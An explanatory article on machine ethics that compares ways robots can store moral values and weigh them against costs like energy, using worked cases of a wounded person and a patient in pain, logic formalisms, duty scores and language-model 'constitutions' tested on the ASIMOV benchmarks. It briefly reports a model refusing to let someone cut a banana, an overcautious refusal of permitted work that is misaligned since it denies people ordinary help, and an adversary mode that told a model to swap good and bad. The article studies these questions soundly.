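# How robots can represent moral values and weigh them against costs

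## Why does a robot need to weigh moral values against costs?

Machine ethics is a field of philosophy and artificial intelligence that studies how machines can take moral considerations into account when they act. Much of the work concerns robots, because they move among people and can injure them or fail to help when they could. A robot that plans for itself commonly chooses by comparing numbers that represent things like energy, time and progress on the task. It is not obvious how to include a broken promise or a person's pain in that comparison. Someone has to decide how the software should represent moral considerations, and how much battery charge or delay they are worth.

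### How a robot selects an action

A robot's architecture is the way its software is divided into parts that handle perception, memory, planning, action selection and execution, and the way these parts exchange information. Action selection starts from the applicable actions, which are those the robot can carry out in its present situation. For example, picking something up is not applicable when the gripper is full. To choose among the applicable actions, the software needs a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome or action a number so that the robot can prefer the higher one. Costs lower this number. The non-moral costs of an action are whatever it uses up or puts at risk, such as energy, time, wear, damage to the robot and delay to its task, leaving aside its moral aspects.

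Since the robot rarely knows for certain how an action will turn out, it works with expected utility, the average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(action) = sum over outcomes of P(outcome | action) × utility(outcome)

*One-Off Decisions*, a section of Poole and Mackworth's textbook on artificial intelligence, illustrates this with a delivery robot going to collect mail. The short route passes some stairs, and the robot has a 0.2 chance of falling down them. The long route cuts that chance to 0.01 but takes much more time. The robot can also wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight.

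| Choice | Chance of a fall | Utility if it falls | Utility if it does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, pads | 0.2 | 35 | 95 | 83 |
| Short way, no pads | 0.2 | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Long way, no pads | 0.01 | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |
| Long way, pads | 0.01 | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |

The robot should put on the pads and take the short way. On the utility scale, the best outcome gets 100 and the worst gets 0. An outcome gets 35 if the person setting the scale would be indifferent between having it for certain and taking a lottery with a 35% chance of the best outcome and a 65% chance of the worst. The choice is then a matter of arithmetic, and small changes in the numbers can alter it. On the short way, for example, the pads are no longer worth the extra weight if the chance of a fall drops below about 13.5%.

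Every figure in that table concerns the robot and its errand, so none of them would change if a child were sitting at the foot of the stairs. The textbook makes a similar point about aircraft maintenance, where the utility function often tracks the company's profit and treats accidents as one more cost, rather than putting safety first as one might hope.

The delivery robot makes only one decision, but a robot that acts repeatedly also has to consider how each action affects what it can do next. Engineers model this with a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, probabilities of moving between states, and a reward for each step. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The model has two states, battery high and battery low. In either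 state the robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring it one, and when the battery is low it can also recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run out, in which case people have to rescue the robot and the reward is −3.

Suppose that searching for one period brings in 3 cans, waiting brings in 1, and a search on a low battery has a 40% chance of running it flat, which carries a penalty of 3. With a low battery and one period left, searching is worth 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 3 = 0.6, waiting is worth 1 and recharging is worth nothing, so the robot does best to wait. With two periods left, it does best to recharge, because it can then search safely and collect 3 cans, whereas searching immediately is worth 2.4 and waiting is worth 2. A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state, and solving an MDP means finding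 the policy with the highest expected total reward.

Whatever the designers leave out of the reward has no influence on that policy. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* mentions that they might give the can-collecting robot a negative reward when it bumps into things or when somebody yells at it. These penalties are probably the closest the example comes to ethics.

### Norms, values and kinds of ethical agent

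A moral value is something that counts morally for or against an action or outcome, such as a life saved or a promise kept. A norm states what an agent must, must not or may do in given circumstances. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) count an instruction to do or avoid something in a certain context as a norm only if enough people in the community follow it and demand that others follow it too. Queuing for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference, because people do not demand it of one another. Values such as fairness and dignity apply across a much wider range of situations than norms do. In early research, the same group asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes such as a boardroom or a jogging path, and 95% of the norms named belonged to only one scene.

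People can judge a norm by how well it serves a value. *Measuring Value Alignment* (2023) does this by applying the norm to a model of the world, seeing how it changes the transitions between states, and checking whether the new transitions lead to states that are preferable according to the value. A tax, for instance, changes what happens to your money on payday. In a robot's software, a norm can rule out an action before the robot compares its options, while a value most naturally goes into the comparison itself.

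A robot can also behave well without storing either. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, the philosopher James Moor (2009) describes four kinds of ethical agent. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have moral consequences, even a digital watch that gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has moral considerations, usually about safety or security, built into its design. For example, aircraft have devices that warn pilots of a possible collision with the ground or another plane, and cash machines check the balance before paying out. An explicit ethical agent can identify and process moral information about a variety of situations and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. A full ethical agent can also do this and has consciousness, intentionality and free will, as normal adult humans do. Moor recommends that robot ethics aim for explicit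 agents, because they use ethics to decide what to do rather than merely acting in line with it.

A can-collecting robot that cuts its motors whenever it touches something is an implicit agent. Its engineers did the moral thinking in advance, and the robot cannot work out that nudging a chair matters less than reaching someone who has collapsed behind it. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be only a matter of degree. A collision penalty in a reward function looks like such a case, because the robot weighs collisions against other things but has no representation of why they are bad.

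### Scheutz's argument

*The need for moral competency in autonomous agent architectures* (Scheutz, 2014), a chapter in a 2016 Springer collection, argues that even a robot with a narrow job needs more than safety by design, because any ordinary decision from daily life can become morally charged. Matthias Scheutz, a computer scientist at Tufts University who builds robot architectures, goes through the fixes that an engineer would be likely to try.

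His example is a robot that comes upon a wounded human. The wounded-person case is an invented version of it, with figures that make each step easy to check. A robot on an errand finds a wounded person. It can carry the person to hospital, which gives a 0.95 chance of survival, or it can call for help and wait, which gives a 0.80 chance. Waiting uses 2 units of energy. Carrying uses 60 units under cost assignment 1 and 600 units under cost assignment 2. The two assignments differ only in the energy used for carrying.

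The obvious first fix is a list of banned actions. The software removes these from the applicable actions, and the robot takes whichever remaining action has the highest utility. This works only if at least one action remains. Suppose the list bans moving a badly injured person, since movement can make an injury worse, and also bans leaving an injured person untreated. If the robot can only carry the person, wait, or do nothing, it has no permitted action, because carrying breaches the first ban and the other two options breach the second.

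The list could be rewritten so that one action, such as standing still, is always permitted. That would work for a robot arm in a factory, but it does not help the wounded person, because the robot can also do harm through inaction, and a list that never bans inaction lets it roll past. Better drafting will not remove every such clash either. Malle and colleagues note that human norms sometimes conflict, so that every action open to an agent violates at least one of them. It can also be hard to tell whether a ban applies. Scheutz notes that an action can be a violation even when its result looks innocent, and that the robot has to keep track of actions and states over time to detect this.

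When every action is banned, the robot still has to do something, and the natural fallback is the action with the highest utility. In an ordinary architecture, however, that utility includes task rewards and costs but not harm. In the wounded-person case, the utility is −2 for waiting and −60 or −600 for carrying, depending on the cost assignment, so the robot waits either way. If it could drive on at no cost, it would do that instead, because it would be choosing between moral violations by how much energy they use.

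So the utility has to include the harm. If a life is worth 1,000 units on the same scale as energy, an action's score is 1,000 times the chance of survival, minus the energy the action uses.

| Action | Value of the chance of survival | Energy cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry, cost assignment 1 | 950 | 60 | 890 |
| Carry, cost assignment 2 | 950 | 600 | 350 |
| Wait, either assignment | 800 | 2 | 798 |

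Under cost assignment 1, carrying the person scores 890 and waiting scores 798, so the robot carries the person. Under cost assignment 2, carrying scores 350 and waiting still scores 798, so the robot waits. Carrying gives the person a better chance of survival, which is worth 150 units in both cases. The decision changes only because carrying costs 58 units more than waiting under cost assignment 1 and 598 units more under cost assignment 2.

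Some sensitivity to cost seems right, since hardly anyone would want a robot to use unlimited energy for a tiny increase in someone's chance of survival. A robot with a nearly flat battery may also be right not to set out, but the survival figure should already include that risk, because carrying the person does not give them a 0.95 chance if the robot might stop halfway. Since the case fixes that chance at 0.95, the 600 units represent only energy, and to save them the robot lets the person's risk of death rise from 5% to 20%. One could still defend the choice, perhaps because other patients will need the robot later in the day, but that defence depends on those patients' lives, which an energy figure does not record.

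Scheutz leaves open how moral and non-moral costs should be combined. Adding them is the easiest method to program, and with these numbers it produces the reversal. Alternatively, some moral claims, such as rights, might override any cost, or the costs themselves might change with the moral situation.

He also doubts that any utility calculation settles a moral dilemma, a situation in which moral principles conflict and every course of action breaches one of them. The calculation always gives the robot something to do, because at least one action has the highest score. This is useful because a robot cannot put off acting forever, but it does not make the action right. The doubt is hard to dismiss when the conflicting principles have no common unit and someone had to invent one.

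Scheutz concludes that robot architectures need explicit representations of norms, principles and values, together with explicit moral reasoning, and that autonomous robots without them will inevitably inflict harm that they could have reduced. The argument supports the need for explicit representations better than it supports the claim that such harm is inevitable. Safeguards of Moor's implicit kind also reduce harm, and Scheutz shows that they are insufficient in some situations. How often a working robot encounters those situations is an empirical question, and the answer presumably differs a good deal between a hospital porter robot and a floor cleaner.

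### The questions that Scheutz left to roboticists

Nobody has yet established what human moral competence consists of, as Scheutz admits, but he thinks that roboticists should start without waiting for the psychologists. He gives them nine questions:

- How can a robot detect that a situation is morally charged, or that it is a dilemma?
- How can it detect that certain actions are impermissible?
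- What representations does moral reasoning need, and how should the robot use them?
- How can it detect that all of its possible actions are impermissible?
- Which of the impermissible actions should it then choose?
- How can moral values enter a utility calculation?
- How can the robot handle the computation and the knowledge that an informed moral decision takes?
- How can it reach a sound decision before time runs out?
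- Will people accept moral robots?

Work on several of them had already begun. Scheutz's laboratory had begun to extend DIARC, its robot architecture, so that the component that executes actions could detect conflicts with norms and prevent impermissible actions and states. In 2014 the US Department of Defense funded a team from five universities to study human moral competence and reproduce parts of it in robots. Tufts University's *Moral Competence in Computational Architectures for Robots* lists the project's results, including papers on how a robot can reject an instruction appropriately and how it can resolve conflicts between norms when outcomes are uncertain.

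Even so, Scheutz (2017), in *The Case for Explicit Ethical Agents*, found no cognitive architecture with even rudimentary moral competence. Robots have since become better with everyday norms. Dell'Anna and Jamshidnejad (2024), in *SONAR*, present a control architecture meant to let robots recognise social norms, act on them and keep learning them while interacting with people. However, knowing how to behave around people is quite different from knowing how much energy to spend on a stranger's survival. Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, judges that artificial agents still fundamentally lack social and moral competence, and gives the example of a voice assistant that does not know why it shouldn't read out the weather report while its owner is asleep. Scheutz and Olson were each arguing for their own line of research, so their verdicts deserve slightly less weight.

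## In what form can a robot store a moral value?

One of Scheutz's nine questions is what representations moral reasoning needs. A robot could store a moral value as a number, an entry in a list of prohibited actions, a logical formula, a set of scores for different duties, or a sentence in English. Each form lets the robot work out some things and not others, and the differences are clearest when the same situation is represented in all five.

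### The pain-medicine case

In *Think and Do the Right Thing*, Scheutz and Malle (2014) describe a robot that looks after a largely immobile patient at home. It must keep the patient's pain as low as possible and consult a remote supervisor before giving any medication. One morning the patient is in excruciating pain. The robot offers to help them find a more comfortable position, but they ask for pain medicine instead. The robot calls the supervisor repeatedly but cannot get through. It knows that the medicine would do no harm in this situation, and it must decide whether to give it without consulting the supervisor.

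Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express this clash precisely. The robot derives O(give the medicine) from the patient's pain and O(do not give the medicine) from the missing permission, where O means "it is obligatory that". Both conclusions follow from its rules and the facts, but it cannot act on both. So a robot can represent its obligations explicitly and reason about them correctly, yet still be unable to decide what to do.

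Scheutz and Malle suggest resolving this conflict with Kant's principle that "ought" implies "can". The robot cannot obtain permission, so it has no obligation to obtain it, and they think it can then also drop the ban on giving medicine without permission. The second step does not follow, because the robot can still withhold medicine when the line is down. To drop the ban, the robot would need to know that the ban exists only to make it call the supervisor. That may be true of a harmless painkiller, but it is surely false of morphine.

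In their view, a human carer's decision would probably depend on how severe the pain was, how much empathy the carer had, and whether the carer was willing to set aside a strict order and could justify doing so to the supervisor afterwards. A stored value should therefore be able to change with context, and the robot should be able to give it as a reason. It also matters whether the robot can learn the value and compare it with a cost.

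### Numbers attached to facts and actions

Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, attach a number to every fact and every action in a robot's planning model. A fact is something that is either true or false in a given state, such as "the patient is in pain". An action has preconditions and effects, and the planner looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal. A negative number marks a fact or action as morally bad, a positive number marks it as good, and zero marks it as neutral. On a consequentialist view, which judges plans by their results, the value of a plan is a sum:

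value of plan = sum of u(fact) over all facts true in the final state

Their worked example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever and diverts it towards one person. Each death counts −1 and each survival +1, so pulling the lever gives 5 − 1 = 4 and refraining gives −5 + 1 = −4. The totals differ by 8, although the outcomes differ by only four lives, because saving a person both removes a −1 and adds a +1. This is harmless if the sum contains only lives. But if an engineer added energy costs on the assumption that a death is worth 1, lives would count for twice as much as intended.

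In the pain-medicine case, suppose the patient being in pain is worth −6, having given medicine without permission is worth −4, and the absence of either is worth 0.

| Plan | Patient in pain | Medicine given without permission | Value of final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the medicine | 0 | −4 | −4 |
| Withhold it | −6 | 0 | −6 |

Giving the medicine has the higher value, but whether the robot should give it depends on which of Krarup and colleagues' three principles is applied to the numbers. Under utilitarianism, a plan is permissible if it leads to one of the best states the robot could reach, so the robot should give the medicine. Their do-no-harm principle rules out any plan that causes a bad fact that still holds at the end. Giving the medicine causes one, the breach of the permission rule. Withholding it leaves the patient in pain, but the robot did not cause that pain, so it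 should withhold the medicine. Their version of deontology judges a plan only by whether it contains an action with a negative number, so the robot must also withhold the medicine if the engineer has marked giving unauthorised medicine as bad in itself.

The sum covers only the final state, so it also misses anything that ends before the plan does. Suppose the robot expects the connection to return in six hours, after which the supervisor will agree. Waiting and then giving the medicine ends with no pain and no breach, so its value is 0, which is higher than the value of giving the medicine immediately, even though the patient spends six hours in excruciating pain. The engineer can fix this by adding a fact such as "the patient suffered for hours", but has to think of it in advance.

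Extra facts also make planning harder. To find a utilitarian plan, the procedure lists every combination of facts and tries them from most to least valuable until it finds one the planner can reach. Each additional fact doubles the number of combinations, so 20 facts give more than a million.

### Sets of impermissible actions and states

DIARC, the architecture from Scheutz's laboratory, has an Action Manager that carries out scripts, which are sequences of actions that lead to a goal. Scheutz and Malle extended it to give each script a set of impermissible actions when the script starts, so the set can differ between situations.

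Before performing an action, the Action Manager checks whether it belongs to the set. If it does, the Action Manager looks for a permissible alternative, and may request a completely different plan from the task planner. If there is no alternative, it uses a moral reasoner, if the robot has one, to determine whether omitting the action would be morally worse than performing it. If the moral reasoner recommends an override, the robot performs the action, but the action stays in the set. Otherwise the script fails. The Action Manager stores a trace of this process, including the alternatives it considered and any override.

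In the pain-medicine case, the set contains "give medicine without permission". When the robot reaches that step in its script, it stops and looks for alternatives, such as moving the patient into a better position or calling someone else. If these fail, a robot without a moral reasoner abandons the script and leaves the patient in pain, because its software has no other way to end the script. A robot with a moral reasoner may give the medicine instead, and its trace will show the supervisor that it broke the rule knowingly and only after trying other things.

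An action is either in the set or outside it, so the set cannot represent one breach as worse than another. The moral reasoner has to do all the weighing, but the set gives it no values to compare. There is also no limit on the time or other resources an alternative may take. If the robot could drive for two hours to fetch a nurse, that would count as a permissible alternative, and the set contains nothing to compare the two hours with.

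Scripts can also specify a goal state instead of particular actions, together with a set of impermissible states. This is often more convenient, because it is easier to prohibit the state "the patient is dehydrated" than to list every way of letting a patient become dehydrated. The Action Manager then has to check whether the goal state is in the set or logically implies any state in it. If the goal state implies none of them, the reasoning may never terminate, so the robot has to stop it at some point. Scheutz and Malle say it is unclear how best to set the limit.

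They describe all this as a first step and report no experiment. A follow-up paper, *Towards Morally Sensitive Action Selection for Autonomous Social Robots* (Scheutz, Malle and Briggs, 2015), presents a first attempt at an execution system that detects some norm violations, consults an ethical reasoner about dilemmas and keeps traces the robot can use to justify its actions.

### Formulas about time

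*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) represents each value as a formula in linear temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. G means "always from now on", F means "at some point", X means "at the next step" and U means "until". The robot works out the sequence of states that a plan would produce and checks each formula against it. The plan satisfies a value if the value's formula is true of that sequence, and violates it otherwise.

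The pain-medicine case needs two formulas:

- G(given → permission): at every step, if the robot has given the medicine, it has permission.
- G(pain → (X ¬pain ∨ XX ¬pain)): whenever the patient is in pain, the pain is gone within two steps.

If each step lasts ten minutes, waiting six hours for the supervisor violates the second formula, even though the patient ends up comfortable. The second formula therefore reflects suffering that the sum over the final state leaves out. Giving the medicine immediately violates the first formula. No plan of any length satisfies both formulas, so Grandi and colleagues would call this a moral conflict.

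Engineers need to word formulas carefully because, in this logic, an "until" formula (written with U) is true only if the awaited event eventually happens. If an engineer writes the permission rule as "the robot has not given the medicine until it has permission" and the supervisor never answers, every plan violates the rule, including one in which the robot never touches the medicine.

Grandi and colleagues sort a robot's values into priority levels, so that when values conflict, the robot drops the lower ones first. If it simply dropped as few values as possible, it would treat killing a human as no worse than leaving a door open, since each violates one value. Their example is a robot that delivers blood in a hospital and finds a person in its way. It can ask the person to move, which causes a delay, or sound a loud horn, which is annoying and, near the operating theatre, dangerous. Avoiding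 danger is at the top level and avoiding annoyance is below it. The robot's own goals, reaching its destination and doing so without delay, normally come last, so it asks. For an urgent delivery, the designer can move these goals above avoiding annoyance, and the robot then uses the horn, except near the theatre. In the pain-medicine case, placing relief above permission would lead the robot to give the medicine.

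Grandi and colleagues acknowledge that formulas are less suited to values that a plan can satisfy to a degree. Under the formula above, relief after 30 minutes and relief after six hours are both violations. Their framework also assumes that every action has a certain outcome in a known environment, so in the wounded-person case it cannot directly represent the difference between a 0.95 and a 0.80 chance of survival. They had not yet tried the framework on a robot. Comparing two given plans is quick, but finding out whether a better plan exists is PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows an efficient general method for problems in that class.

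When a robot takes its plans from a language model, a software guard can monitor its behaviour and block any step that would violate a temporal formula. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) objects that such guards stop the task along with the hazard and work poorly when the instruction is harmless but danger develops later. For example, a guard that enforces the permission rule would block the medicine without addressing the pain.

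### Scores for several duties

A robot can also store a vector for each action, which is a list with one score for each duty. Each score shows how far the action satisfies or violates that duty. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Anderson use this form for an eldercare robot. One of the robot's duties is to stay ready for work, and it chooses between actions using a principle learned from cases. The duties, scores and principle below are invented to show how the form works.

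Scores run from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for full satisfaction.

| Duty | Give | Withhold | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relieve pain | +2 | −2 | +4 |
| Act only with permission | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Respect the patient's request | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Stay ready for work | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot needs a principle that turns the differences into a choice. The principle could set a threshold for each duty. For example, the robot may give the medicine if doing so scores at least 3 points better on pain and no more than 2 points worse on permission. In this case, it gives the medicine. If the robot added up the differences instead, a large enough gain on one duty could make up for any loss on another, whereas a threshold limits the loss. If the drug were dangerous and giving it without permission scored 4 points worse on permission, the robot would have to withhold it however bad the pain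 was.

A learning program can set the thresholds from cases on which people agree. Suppose a group of nurses say that the robot should give the medicine in the case above but withhold it from a patient with a mild ache, for whom the difference on pain is only +1 and the other differences are the same. A pain threshold of 2, 3 or 4 fits both answers. For a patient with a difference of +3, the robot would give the medicine if the threshold were 2 or 3 and withhold it if the threshold were 4. The agreed cases do not settle what this patient should get, so the program needs another case or an assumption.

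A robot that learns the principle still needs the scores. Someone must decide that unauthorised medicine violates the permission duty by 1 and not by 2, or write software that judges this from what the robot perceives.

### Written rules for a language model

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, from a 1942 story, require a robot to protect humans, then to obey them, then to protect itself. In 2009 roboticists explained that they could not program the laws because the laws were in English. That objection is much weaker now that language models can read instructions and vision-language models can apply them to camera images. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) put a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language, at the start of the model's prompt. The model receives an image, a description of the context and a proposed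 instruction, and determines whether the instruction violates the constitution. It can also give a reason, cite the relevant rule and suggest a safer instruction.

The Google DeepMind group had a model write most of the rules. The model started from ordinary photographs taken by robots and people wearing cameras, proposed a dangerous change such as putting a chainsaw on a table, and had an image generator make the change. It then wrote contexts, good and bad instructions, and rules against the bad ones, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being". Another program merged the rules into one list, leaving out any that overlapped or conflicted with rules already on it.

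A further step amends rules that are too rigid. The model generates a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewrites the rule to cover it, and repeats. For instance, Asimov's First Law might stop a robot from performing life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient, so the amended version refers to minimising harm.

In the pain-medicine case, one rule might tell the robot to look after the patient's well-being and another to get permission before giving medicine. The model could classify giving the medicine as a violation of the permission rule and withholding it as a violation of the well-being rule. An amendment might let the robot give medicine without permission if the supervisor is unreachable, the medicine is known to be safe for this patient and the pain is severe. This is close to what a sensible carer would say, but it leaves the model to determine what counts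 as severe.

To test the constitutions, Sermanet and colleagues built the ASIMOV benchmark. Its validation set contains 2,273 instructions and actions, with 1,140 human labels. The questions draw on the altered photographs, on reports of injuries from US emergency departments, and on dilemmas, some from science fiction. The score is the percentage of answers that match human judgements of whether an instruction is undesirable. In an adversary mode, they also told the model to swap good and bad but still obey its constitution strictly. This shows how much of the guidance comes from the rules and how much from the model's own judgement. The scores below are for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

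| Constitution | Length in characters | Normal mode | Adversary mode | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Two-line "good person" rule, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

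Nearly all of the improvement from 58.6% to the best average, 84.3%, comes from adversary mode. In normal mode, the longest constitution scores about 4 points higher than no constitution, and the two-line rule does slightly better still. Part of that 4-point gain may come from the wording of the question, because without a constitution the group had to ask whether the instruction was undesirable, which is more ambiguous than asking whether it breaks a rule. Long lists seem to help mainly when something has corrupted the model's judgement. Amendment does not always help. Five rounds raised the average of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, while ten rounds lowered that of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

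In a live demonstration, the model refused to let someone cut a banana because a rule protected fragile objects. It also classed an egg as a living thing that it should not harm, which some people would agree with. The group concludes that no constitution is perfect and that the model has to interpret the rules with common sense. They leave detecting conflicts between rules, which is the problem in the pain-medicine case, to future work.

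The models in that study are now old, and later tests cover more than whether a model can judge an instruction. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, which also tests whether models notice danger developing in a video and respect the limits of a particular robot body, such as its reach or the force it may use. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, every major model in the ASIMOV-2.0 study violated at least 30% of the constraints when it had to consider the robot's body, physics and images together. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, all since replaced by newer ones. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests of rule-following and yes-or-no judgements do not adequately show whether a model understands a hazard. Its benchmark has 1,092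 tasks about a single moment and 540 about longer sequences.

In July 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2, a family of models for controlling robots, along with another benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic. The benchmark measures whether the model that plans for the robot refuses unsafe calls to its tools, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a human to intervene when it is uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Asking a human to intervene comes closest to the pain-medicine case, except that there the human does not answer. In the developer's own results, the planning model beats its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions, and it stops a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*). The model card, *Gemini Robotics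 ER 2* (Google DeepMind, 2026), forbids users to rely on the company's robotics models for safety-critical work, including healthcare, so nobody could properly use them for the patient in pain.

### Context, reasons, learning and cost

The table compares the five forms as the systems above use them. Other designs attach numerical weights to norms, sort moral considerations by type, or have the robot simulate each action and score the outcome.

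| Form | Can it depend on context? | Can the robot give it as a reason? | Can the robot learn it? | Can the robot compare it with a cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on facts and actions | Only through extra facts | Yes, together with a principle | Engineers set the numbers | Yes, on a shared scale |
| Impermissible sets | Yes, each script gets its own set | Yes, from the stored trace | Engineers supply the sets | No |
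| Temporal formulas | Yes, through conditions in the formula | Yes, as the value that decided | Engineers write the formulas | Only as a true-or-false fact |
| Duty scores | Yes, the scores can change | Yes, as the duties that decided | Yes, the principle comes from cases | Through a duty such as readiness |
| Written rules | Yes, as the model interprets them | Yes, but it may not be the real cause | Yes, from images | Only in words |

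All five forms can respond to context, but the first four require someone to anticipate what will matter. If the engineer hasn't included a fact, condition or duty for allergies, the robot will treat an allergic patient like any other. A vision-language model might notice an allergy bracelet even if no written rule mentions it. That flexibility is the main attraction of written rules, but it also led to the banana being counted as fragile.

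A robot's reasons are useful only if people understand them. Krarup and colleagues tested this with 300 people recruited online and analysed the responses of 245. Each participant read a robot's verdict on the trolley problem with an explanation based on one of the three principles, then predicted what the same robot would conclude about pushing a man off a bridge to stop a trolley. People who had read that saving five lives is better than saving one were more likely to expect the robot to approve of pushing than people who had read either of the other explanations. They had therefore picked up the principle from a sentence or two. Explanations that also discussed the alternative action did not have a significantly larger effect. The study used only one pair of closely related dilemmas and did not measure whether people agreed with the robot.

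A robot's explanation is honest only if the reason it gives also led to the decision. When the robot compares two plans by ranked formulas, one value or set of values always decides between them, and the robot can name it. Krarup and colleagues' method can explain just as exactly why a plan is impermissible. If a plan contains two bad actions, either is enough to rule it out, and the robot has to avoid both to make the plan permissible. A language model generates its reason as more text, and nothing in the method guarantees that the cited rule produced the verdict.

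Learning saves engineers from foreseeing every case, but people still have to provide the examples and check the results. Sermanet and colleagues want people to review and edit every constitution before a robot uses it. Such a review is realistic for 32 short rules, but it is hard to imagine anyone carefully checking 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel.

Only the first form lets the robot compare a moral value with any amount of energy or time. Duty scores can include a cost if it affects a duty. For example, a nearly flat battery lowers the score for staying ready for work, but using 60 units of energy instead of 2 makes no difference while the battery is full. A temporal formula can contain a fact such as "used more than 100 units". In the wounded-person case, carrying the person would then satisfy an energy limit under cost assignment 1 and break it under cost assignment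 2. But the formula would treat 101 units and 600 units as the same violation. A written rule can put safety before efficiency, but it can't specify how much efficiency a small improvement in safety is worth. Numbers can, if someone can say how many units of energy a broken promise or an hour of pain is worth.

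## Can every moral requirement be expressed as a utility?

### The expected-utility theorem

A theorem from 1947 seems to promise the numbers that a designer needs. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an agent that compares gambles, where a gamble is a set of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In the wounded-person case, carrying and waiting are both gambles on the person's survival. In its usual modern form, the theorem rests on four axioms about the agent's preferences:

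- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, mixing both of them in the same proportion with any third gamble does not change that preference.

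If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. A designer can change only the function's scale and zero point, by multiplying every utility by the same positive number or adding the same constant to all of them. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves that the function exists and is unique up to these changes, using Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step of the proof.

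Under cost assignment 1, for example, carrying scored 890 and waiting scored 798. Halving both scores and subtracting 100 gives 345 and 299, and the robot still carries the person. But the designer cannot rescale energy alone, because that can reverse the decision, as the change to cost assignment 2 did.

The theorem turns preferences into numbers, so it helps only someone who already knows which gambles the robot should prefer. A robot whose only goal is to save energy satisfies all four axioms, and it will leave the wounded person on the ground. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019), in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, point out that these utilities measure what somebody prefers, possibly out of prejudice. Utilitarian philosophers use "utility" to mean something they consider valuable in itself, such as happiness.

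Observing people does not close this gap. Kim and colleagues discuss the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars. Another group used these answers to infer the utilities that people implicitly assign to different victims. If a culture values the members of a minority less, the utilities inferred from its choices will be lower for them. The designers could leave ethnicity out of the questions, but that would itself be an ethical choice that did not come from the data.

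The axioms can also conflict with a moral requirement. Suppose a robot has one dose of a medicine and two patients with equal claims to it, and is indifferent about which patient gets it. Independence then requires the robot to be indifferent between giving the dose to the second patient and tossing a coin for it, although many people would consider the coin toss fairer. The designer can keep the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully, so that "the second patient got the dose after a fair draw" and "the second patient got the dose because the robot picked them" are different outcomes with different utilities.

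### Rewriting moral rules as rankings of outcomes

Philosophers use the same method on a much larger scale. According to consequentialist theories, an action is right if no available alternative has a better outcome. Many moral rules seem not to fit these theories, because they forbid certain actions even when those actions would have the best outcomes. Philosophers "consequentialise" such a rule by finding a way to rank outcomes so that the actions with the best outcomes are exactly the actions the rule permits.

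Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, quotes the philosopher James Dreier's 1993 recipe, which is to treat the features of an action that are relevant under a theory as part of the action's consequences. Portmore (2007), in *Consequentializing Moral Theories*, argues that any plausible theory can be rewritten in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes a mechanical version, which identifies the available actions that the original theory permits and ranks all their outcomes above those of the forbidden actions.

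A promise is fairly easy to express as a utility, although its force comes from the past. Suppose a robot has promised a patient to be back by three o'clock. If the outcome included only what the robot's action causes, coming back at four might look just as good if the patient did not mind. Consequentialisers therefore count everything that would be true if the robot came back at four, including that it had broken a promise. The designer can give that fact a negative utility. In an MDP, where the reward depends on the current state and action, the state must also contain a record of the promise. "In the corridor at three with a promise outstanding" and "in the corridor at three with no promise" become separate states, even though the robot's cameras show the same corridor in both.

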